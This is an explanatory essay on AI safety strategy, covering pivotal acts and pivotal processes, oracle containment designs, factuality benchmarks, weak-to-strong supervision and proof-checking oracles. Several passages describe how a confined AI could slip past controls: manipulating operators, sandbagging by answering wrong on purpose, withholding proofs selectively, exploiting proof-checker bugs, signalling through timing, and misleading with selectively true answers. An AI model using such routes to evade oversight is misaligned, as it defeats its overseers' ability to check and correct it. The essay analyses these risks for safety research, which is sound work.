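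Researchers call these two scenarios fast and slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first group to reach very powerful AI has no close competitors, so whatever it does next decides the future, and it makes sense to ask what its one act should be. In a slow takeoff, many groups have systems of similar strength, which can help contain each new system as it arrives. An AI that would be overwhelming today might then be only a little ahead of the others.

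In such a world, Christiano says, aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, providing convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. By "free energy" he means unexploited opportunities, such as profitable work that nobody is doing yet.

None of these has to be pivotal. The Arbital definition excludes such contributions because each is one input among many, but Christiano claims that many inputs may be enough. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50%, and ten separate measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. Together they would bring it down to about 5%, although no single measure removes more than ten percentage points. This calculation assumes that the measures don't all fail for the same reason. If Yudkowsky is right that a sufficiently capable AI would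 get past every ordinary safeguard, ten such measures would protect against that AI no better than one.

Ngo complained that talking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". If people assume that the world will end unless somebody does something drastic, any modest proposal looks like a failure to face facts. Yudkowsky replied that a lot of people become optimistic by supposing that less dangerous uses of AI could save the world, so he thought it was important to settle whether they could. They agreed to keep to one line of discussion and continued with Yudkowsky's framing.

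### Using AI for alignment research

Ngo's first suggestion for a pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having AI build nanotechnology. An AI designing nanotechnology has to understand chemistry and engineering, while one that solved alignment would have to write code for other AI systems and understand human psychology in great detail. Those were the things he least wanted a dangerous system to think about. He said that if developers could align an AI well enough to trust it with alignment research, they should first use a less well-aligned one for some other pivotal act.

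Ngo hoped that an AI that solves intellectual problems would be safer than one that acts in the world. Yudkowsky replied that an answer is an action once somebody reads it. Ngo then described an AI that only writes plans for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but said that someone could make it dangerous just by describing the real situation to it. He thought the danger came from searching for a plan that succeeds, regardless of who carries it out. As a joke, he offered a program that would very safely print the instruction "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That safety would not extend to a plan that nobody could have thought of without the AI.

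Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, the fraction would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

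Christiano expects AI systems to help in more ordinary ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems in them and proposing changes. They will do this in a small way at first, long before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can do that, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He thinks the first AI systems to carry out impressive engineering projects will probably have trained on small tasks with quick feedback, and will combine the skills they learned there in large projects alongside many people. He also thinks people could check what the systems produce, since in nearly every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

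He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem by itself. If people can't work out how to align AI, it isn't clear why AI systems should be able to. AI might also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Developers can use tests to score how capable a system is, but they have no comparable score for whether it is aligned, so it may be much easier to train AI systems to do capabilities research.

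Christiano's view of checking fits most research well. People can run a new piece of software or measure the strength of a new alloy. It fits less well if a proposed method for aligning very powerful AI has a flaw that appears only in systems too powerful for researchers to test safely. They could then check many of the steps but not the one that mattered. Even so, developers can test his approach in stages because it divides the work into small pieces that people can inspect, whereas an AI that burns all GPUs would have to get the whole operation right at once.

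### Too much power in one laboratory

Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough force to overwhelm any opposition. The laboratory would then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same force would let the laboratory impose any world order it liked, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility.

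Christiano thinks that choosing this route over ordinary politics requires extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail. Someone with deep knowledge of government might have grounds for that confidence, but Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky does. He agrees that a ban on powerful AI would be difficult, and he says the response to COVID made him less sure that humanity would rise to a new challenge. But he gives a major policy change much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving by any means.

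Andrew Critch argues that a laboratory would do harm merely by planning a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers an organisation that means to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking, destroying hardware, running media campaigns against competitors or making threats. It would have to hire people who could tolerate an extremely hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting it. As it grew, its staff would suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If it built something powerful, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could intervene. Competitors would hear about this from departing employees, fear for their own safety and take more risks to get to AGI first.

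Critch said he had heard the argument for such a plan from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. It starts from two premises, that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first safe project lets the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. Critch more or less agrees with both. The argument concludes that the first project should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He thinks this doesn't follow, because a company could instead show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI. He supports developing ways to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to do it.

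A commenter replied that people who favour drastic action by one group have given up hope of persuading the world's institutions, not made a logical mistake. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone whose warnings the United Nations ignores.

In September 2021, Ngo had suggested to Yudkowsky something similar to Critch's demonstrations. One of his ideas was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. The other was to use arguments, demonstrations or proofs to frighten the world's main decision-makers into slowing down. Yudkowsky answered that countries would never agree to strict enough monitoring, and that if they would, they could start without waiting for AI. He called the second idea superhuman manipulation, which he said was about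 the worst ability anyone could try to align.

His answer is convincing for an AI that composes irresistible arguments, but much less so for a demonstration. If a laboratory shows officials a system breaking into a secure network, the officials learn something true by watching, and the system doesn't need to be good at persuasion. People also could not have given this demonstration before the system existed. Officials might still not act sensibly afterward. In the group chat, Yudkowsky predicted that public fear of AI might lead governments to conclude that they had to build AGI first, so that the good side would have it.

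Another commenter on Critch's post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build a perfect AI in a basement and ignore politics, while someone with unlimited political power wouldn't need the AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked this framing. The commenter added that weaker and less general systems are safer to align and test. The more that governments and companies do themselves, the less they need the AI to do, and the closer its real tasks can be to the ones they tested it on.

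### Pivotal processes

Critch developed his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, and he takes this as a reason for no single group to try one. But he still thinks humanity needs to change course. He suggests a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each make part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that knock out electronics) to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them, and various states installed them on their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer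 because the world would change piece by piece, and more practical because it would not constantly alarm everyone else. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough, but he doesn't claim that it would succeed.

In the first comment under the post, Yudkowsky asks what "way more secure" means and who would run the pulse devices. He argues that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and that some countries would refuse. He asks what violence Critch would use against them, and whether the world dictatorship in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He explains that he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be honest about how frightening these ideas are, and that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

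Other commenters found practical problems. Software that can recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, take in a lot of information and receive frequent updates, which would make it easier for a clever AI to hack. The AI might also find computers that the pulses couldn't reach. And if the system were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it isn't clear what it should do, especially as it might be mistaken.

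These are serious problems for the immune system, but they would be at least as serious if a single laboratory built it. Sharing the work among many states doesn't make the result gentler or reduce the ability it requires, but it does change who holds the power and how much warning everyone else gets. A country that installs such devices under its own laws can refuse or remove them, which would make the process less threatening and less reliable.

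Some defenders of pivotal acts welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and objected only to treating pivotal acts as shameful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. If everyone has learned to regard such acts as villainous, humanity will be badly prepared if it does need one. Critch worries that open support for pivotal acts makes other developers afraid. The two concerns are hard to reconcile because a laboratory can't easily discuss how it might disable its competitors without giving them a reason to hurry.

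Another proposal is to stop arguing about pivotal acts and talk instead about an "AI defense system", meaning any arrangement that protects the world against unaligned AI. This avoids some of the political disputes and leaves open what the defence would look like and who would run it. It also keeps Yudkowsky's point that somebody must align an AI capable enough to help with that defence. Like any attempt to hold back rivals indefinitely, the system would have to keep working for as long as the danger lasted.

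### From a minimal AGI to a halt

MIRI once planned for a minimal aligned AGI, a system just capable enough to end the danger from other AI projects. It now calls for an international halt to AGI development. Both positions are compatible with the argument in *AGI Ruin*. If weak systems can't stop the other projects, people must either align a strong one or prevent everyone from building one. Someone who loses hope of aligning one in time is left with trying to prevent its development.

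In 2021, Yudkowsky had little hope for the second either. He said the main difficulty was technical, because even a handful of cooperating projects or major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computer industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth "was never going to go down that route". When someone suggested using public fear to slow research, he asked what purpose the delay would serve if everyone died at the end.

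In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that governments would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. Christiano had pointed out much the same danger. A laboratory preparing a pivotal act would have to keep it secret from every major intelligence service until the last moment, and a country that suspected such a plan would have good reason to strike first. Fear of sabotage might also discourage governments from racing, and so have some of the effect of a halt without a treaty. The threat would work best against large data centres, which are hard to hide, but would do little about the hobbyists and small companies at the end of Yudkowsky's list.

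In 2026, AI laboratories and some of their own staff called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work. This is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act, since it relies on many organisations holding back. Yudkowsky had accepted that something like it was possible in 2021, after Critch reminded him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. He thought at least some leaders of the top laboratories would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that even one extra year was worth having. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond those laboratories. A slower pace would give developers time for more tests between capability levels, but only while groups outside the agreement stayed behind.

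## Testing on questions with known answers

Asking questions seems like the mildest way to test a powerful AI system, because the reply has no effect until somebody acts on it. Testers who already know the answer don't need to act on the reply, so they can grade it and delete it.

### The case for oracles

People who propose building oracles hope that a system could stay this harmless in real use. An oracle affects the world only through the people who read its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) turned to oracles because making superintelligent systems safe in general had proved harder than expected. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) describe two benefits that supporters expect: developers might not have to solve alignment before building an oracle, and they could then ask it to help design safe systems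 that act on their own.

*Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, largely because it could manipulate its users. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, the paper warns that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". Even an altruist could be tempted by an offer to end poverty or disease. Sarma and Hay's list of precautions includes locking up the hardware, running the system in a simulated world, allowing only yes or no answers, and resetting it after each question so that it can't manipulate a user over many conversations.

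In 2017, Sarma and Hay thought that question-answering products such as IBM's Watson were poor models for studying oracles, which are AI systems confined to answering questions. Companies had built these products in very different ways, and it was unclear whether the products would still matter as parts of much more advanced systems. Sarma and Hay turned to mathematical software instead. Since then, language models have become the leading general-purpose AI systems. A developer can give the same model a quiz one day and control of a computer the next, so a model that does well on the quiz is not confined to answering questions.

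### Scoring answers and confidence

The simplest score is the percentage of right answers. Guessing can only raise this score, so a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know will beat an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. Users also need to know how much to trust each answer. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Checking this takes many questions, because a system that is right only 60% of the time still has about a one in four chance of getting exactly four out of five right.

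The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both knowledge and calibration. For each answer, the tester takes the stated probability that it is right, subtracts 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete confidence in answers that were all wrong. Here is an invented example with five answers:

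| Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 90% | Wrong | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 80% | Right | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 50% | Wrong | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The squares add up to 1.27, which gives a Brier score of 0.254. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 a system would score by answering "50%" every time, even though this system got three out of five right. The confident mistake accounts for most of the total. If the system had given that answer with 60% confidence instead of 90%, its score would have been 0.164.

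Under this rule, where lower scores are better, a system always gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for exaggerating to 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

Calibration alone is not enough. A system that gets 55% of questions right and assigns 55% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

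### What current models score

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a widely used test, in late 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride college team in the 2017–18 season. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* notes that the original selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it.

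In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the original test had errors in its answer key and many repetitive questions. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of all its questions had a date as the answer. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and replaced many exact figures with acceptable ranges. Correcting the errors made the test easier, so they also removed questions that leading models all answered correctly, and average scores ended up almost unchanged.

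The main score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6. It attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.9% of those right. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3 because it attempted just 35.5%, but its answers were almost as reliable, with 54.1% right. Per thousand questions, Gemini gave about 436 wrong answers and Opus about 163. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, Opus was the better system to ask. That ratio could be far higher for a question on which something dangerous depends.

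Google DeepMind (2025) later reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% of these questions right. On FACTS, the company's broader set of factuality tests, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 68.8%. One part of FACTS tests what models remember from training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the questions in this part reflect what many users ask about, and that Wikipedia has to support every answer, since models have probably seen it during training. The designers avoided yes or no questions because a model can guess the answer.

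The designers of these tests deliberately kept hard questions, so the scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The tests mostly measure memory. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly. Google also designed two of the tests on which its own models lead. Another weakness is that a language model marks the replies. When Haas and colleagues ran the original marking instructions ten times on the same replies, the grades for hedged answers and approximate numbers often differed between runs.

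*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that penalises wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are easy or ambiguous. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a partly right answer or declining to answer earns nothing. The test's index is the total points as a percentage of the number of questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

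Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A system that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for that model. By April 2026 the top score on the website of Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, was 33, and in early September the site listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

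The published figures also show roughly how many wrong answers each model gave, since the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Index | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
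| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

Most of the improvement has come from models answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't get the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining about three times in four, compared with about half the time for Claude 4.1 Opus. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since released version 1.1 of the test, and the later scores may come from different questions. The lowest rate on the September list was 1%, from a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it didn't answer correctly.

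The scoring rule also limits what the test can show about calibration. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above 50%. The index therefore rewards a model for answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, but not for distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 99% chance. If a wrong answer lost 99 points instead of one, a model could expect to gain from answering only when its chance of being right was above 99%. That rule would be closer to what people need when they can act on a system's advice only once.

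### Questions whose answers nobody knows

People build a powerful system to ask it things they don't know. Those questions have no answer key, and they differ systematically from test questions. They are usually harder, and some are questions that experts have tried and failed to answer. Researchers have studied two ways to address this problem. Both use questions that only some people or models can answer as a stand-in for questions that nobody can.

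One approach is to train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. Hase and colleagues tried this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Models trained only on the easier questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The most likely reason is that the models had learned much of the knowledge in earlier training, and the extra training mainly taught them to use it.

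Sun and colleagues extended the idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained one model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems, then used its grades to improve another model's work on harder problems. This worked without any human feedback on the harder problems. But it helped that good solutions to hard mathematics problems look a lot like good solutions to easier ones. It isn't clear that a good plan for reorganising the world's computer security looks like a good answer to any question people have already graded.

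The other approach is to have a weak supervisor train a stronger model, as people would have to do with a system more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of people. They trained a small model on a task, had it label a set of examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's performance and that of a large model trained on correct labels. For example, suppose the small model scored 60% and the large model could reach 90% with correct labels. If the large model reached 84% with the small model's labels, it would have recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap.

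The large models consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, supervised by a model about as good as GPT-2, nearly reached the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its training was adjusted to encourage it to stick to its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where it usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is a bad sign for alignment, since judging replies is closer to what supervisors of a powerful AI would need to do.

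A strong model can do better than its supervisor when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. If a supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, the simplest pattern that fits the labels is still the right one. But if it is always wrong about one kind of example, the model can learn that error as a pattern. Yudkowsky makes this objection to learning from human feedback in the list of dangers that MIRI publishes. He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. Burns and colleagues recognised a related problem, that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because they will have read a great deal of human writing.

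In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, so they could check whether the method had worked. If the method stopped working on questions nobody can answer, its answers would be just as fluent, and the developers couldn't score them to detect the failure.

### Whether people could check the answers

People can go beyond questions with known answers if they can recognise a good answer when they see one. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number may take an enormous amount of computing, but checking them takes one multiplication. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues from practical experience in research and development that checking is easier than producing in nearly every field. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, in arguing that people could not verify the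 pivotal acts an AI proposed.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't fully predict the effects of a plan they couldn't have made themselves. Such a plan must depend on something they don't know, he says, and it takes effect through the real world, which nobody understands completely. He concludes that if people can fully predict the effects of an AI's plans in some field, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. He compares the problem to showing thirteenth-century people the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they hadn't discovered.

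The air conditioner comparison also gives Christiano some support. If those people could build the machine, they could switch it on and feel the cold air. Researchers do much of their checking by trying things out, which can be very reliable even when nobody understands why something works. But running an air conditioner for an afternoon would not reveal a coolant that slowly poisons people, and nobody can test the whole plan for a pivotal act without carrying it out.

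Checking also becomes harder if the producer is trying to get past the checker. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 have a serious flaw, and they catch 95 of those. Of the 905 proposals they accept, only five, or about 0.6%, would be flawed. That figure depends on the flaws being honest mistakes. A system that wanted a flawed proposal accepted could look for flaws that reviewers tend to miss, and their record with honest mistakes would be of little use in predicting how often it succeeded. Most researchers check the work of colleagues who are not trying to deceive them, so Christiano's evidence is weakest here.

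Yudkowsky adds that an AI that understood its situation could choose its answers to hide how capable it was. This would undermine the known-answer test too, because a system with a low score might have answered wrong on purpose, though a high score would still show that it can answer the questions.

Even if Christiano is right about most research, Yudkowsky's position is stronger for plans that are too large to try out and come from a system nobody yet trusts. A developer could reduce the disagreement by asking only for answers that people can check, but it would lose the help that made the system seem worth building.

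### True answers that mislead

An oracle could also do harm without giving a wrong answer. Suppose officials ask it about safety problems at one laboratory. It could describe five real problems and leave out that every other laboratory has the same five. If it had 20 relevant facts and room for five, it could choose among 15,504 true answers. Some would lead officials to close the laboratory, and others would lead them to ignore it. A benchmark that compares answers with a key would mark them all correct.

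Sarma and Hay also warn that a system could carry out a complicated plan without its users noticing, by giving answers that are too hard to verify. Limiting the system to yes or no leaves it little choice in what to say when a question is precise and people can check the answer. The limit helps much less with a question like "Is this plan safe?", where people may disagree about what counts as safe and can't check the answer. Twenty yes or no answers can also distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a long series of unverifiable answers could greatly influence a project.

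Resetting the system after each question would stop it from building on what it had learned about a user, but it could still slant every answer in the same direction, since that takes no memory. The strictest precaution is to let no one read the answer and have a program output only whether it is correct, which is possible for mathematical proofs.

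## Testing on machine-checkable proofs

The idea of an AI whose answers nobody reads comes from an unfinished dialogue on Arbital between the characters Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an oracle, because that sounds safe. Bob, who works at MIRI, keeps finding ways for it to go wrong, and Alice keeps adding restrictions until he can't find any more.

### From an oracle to a single bit

Bob first argues that if the system's makers get its goals wrong, it may pursue a goal other than answering questions, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define precisely. He also considers what would be lost by limiting the system to answering questions. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. An oracle could do this only by explaining how to build the genie, and then it would be no safer than the genie. He says an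 oracle that was only 0.01% safer wouldn't be worth the loss.

Alice thinks she can make the oracle far safer than that:

| Alice's restriction | What it guards against | Bob's next worry |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and one radio link for the answers | The AI acting on the world directly | The radio waves depend on currents inside the computer, which the AI might learn to control |
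| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | The AI working out how to control the radio waves | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| No information about humans | Manipulation | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | Messages long enough to carry a hidden purpose | The time it takes to answer also carries information |
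| Control over the timing | Signals hidden in the delay | A few bits seem too little to be useful |
| A question about which of two policies would better end the danger from AI | Uselessness | Nobody can trust the answer |
| Proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, which a program checks, giving only a 1 or a 0 before thermite destroys it | The AI choosing what to tell people | The system is useless |

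Bob distrusts even a one-bit answer about policy. Alice argues that the AI couldn't coordinate with other AIs that don't exist yet. Bob insists that it could, and that any answer might therefore be an attempt to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

The last design avoids this because the AI no longer gives an opinion. The proofs have to be in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI can't change whether the chosen theorem has a proof from those axioms. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work".

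Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob objects that this is one more contribution to a large pool, which the definition of a pivotal act excludes. He adds that MIRI rarely has a theorem that it knows it wants and only needs to prove. If MIRI had owned the oracle all along, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would again give the AI a wide output channel, and that it might slip a deadly flaw into a design for future AI.

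The final design still leaves the AI one choice: whether to produce a proof. A 1 is informative, but a 0 could mean that no proof exists, that the AI couldn't find one, or that it withheld one. The AI might steer researchers from one approach to another by failing selectively. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the whole list of theorems before they start, but they then couldn't use early results to choose later theorems.

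### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A checker only has to compare the pattern of each line with the rules, so it can be a very small program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to one with 300 lines of Python code that can check any proof in standard set theory. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

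A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it. A valid proof from a hostile AI is as good as one from an honest mathematician, so people can accept it without trusting the source. For the same reason, a correct proof is poor evidence that the source is trustworthy. Only valid proofs pass, so a well-meaning system and a treacherous one will both submit valid proofs if they are trying to pass. The test measures capability very well but provides almost no evidence of how the system would behave where no checker limits it.

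The guarantee also depends on the checker and the computer it runs on. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, describe a bug in the core of Coq, a widely used proof assistant, that briefly let it certify false theorems in the early 2010s. They also mention the 1994 Pentium chip, which got some divisions wrong, and Ken Thompson's demonstration that a tampered compiler can corrupt a program whose source code is sound. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a bug that lets a false theorem through, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted would benefit from finding one. Running each proof through several checkers written by different people would help, because the AI would need a usable fault in all of them.

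Machine-checkable proofs are often too long for people to check by reading. Yu and Jia discuss a computer proof about colouring whole numbers that takes up roughly 200 terabytes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Someone who read 1,000 steps an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to read 300 million steps.

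### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement means what people intended. Lean, the programming language and proof assistant in which much recent AI mathematics is written, has a simple example. Its natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers made the result 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Lean accepts both of these lines:

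```lean
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := by decide
example : (2 : Int) - 3 = -1 := by decide
```

The first is about natural numbers and the second about integers, which include negative numbers. Neither is a bug, but the rule can catch people out. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a machine never uses more energy than its limit, and writes the requirement as "the limit minus the energy used is at least 0":

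```lean
theorem within_limit (limit used : Nat) : limit - used ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof for every limit and every amount of energy. If the limit is 10 and the machine uses 1,000, Lean calculates 10 − 1,000 as 0, and 0 is at least 0. The theorem is true, but the engineer learns nothing about the machine from it. The correct requirement is `used ≤ limit`, which nobody can prove without facts about how the machine works. A mathematician who saw a one-line proof of the whole safety requirement would probably become suspicious. With a provability oracle, nobody would see the proof, because the system destroys it and reports only a 1.

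Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath tests of mathematical ability, has compiled 68 open problems stated in Lean so that a computer can check any solution. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch warns that these may still contain errors, although they are fairly simple and have passed its first review.

A different mismatch arises when an AI translates an ordinary written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither (x − 1)² nor x + 1 is negative in that range. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it quietly replaced the wrong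 factorisation with the correct one. The Lean proof passed even though the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. They say the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

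This second kind of mismatch matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the written argument. It wouldn't affect the provability oracle, which doesn't produce one. The oracle's users would only need to get the statement right, though they would have to do so every time.

### Getting more out of a checker

One response to *AGI Ruin* tried to answer Bob's charge of uselessness by extending what a checker can verify. An ordinary proof checker handles questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, a class known as NP. For example, a completed sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution. It's much less obvious what short evidence could show that a very large puzzle has no solution.

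Interactive proofs let the checker ask questions and make random choices that the prover can't see. For example, a colour-blind woman might hold two socks that a friend claims are different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks if she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the socks differ, but can only guess if they are identical. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers she can be nearly certain that the socks differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

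Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker using this kind of method can verify answers to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They include finding perfect play in many board games on boards of any size. A position takes little memory to store, but working through all the possible continuations could take longer than the age of the universe.

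This would let the oracle produce designs as well as verdicts. People would write a mathematical specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, or the first alphabetically if several tied. They could then extract the design one bit at a time, starting by asking whether it begins with a 0. A design of 1,000 bits would take roughly 1,000 questions. Only one design could be correct, so the AI's only choice would still be whether to answer or refuse.

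Under the proposal, a design for nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, if anyone could specify one mathematically. The more certain uses, such as proving theorems, finding software flaws and breaking codes, would probably not be pivotal, and news of them might attract more investment in powerful AI. Nobody knew how much extra computing the AI would need to take part in such an exchange. The specification is also a source of danger, because the shortest design that satisfies it may do something harmful that nobody thought to forbid, even though no one chose the design with bad intentions.

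*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers twenty uses. They include encryption that no future AI could break, programs whose effects are limited in space and time, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". The list also includes making money on the stock market and proving or disproving the existence of God. Its author assumed the oracle could, by itself, turn a question into a formal statement if the question was written about as carefully as a Mathematical Olympiad problem.

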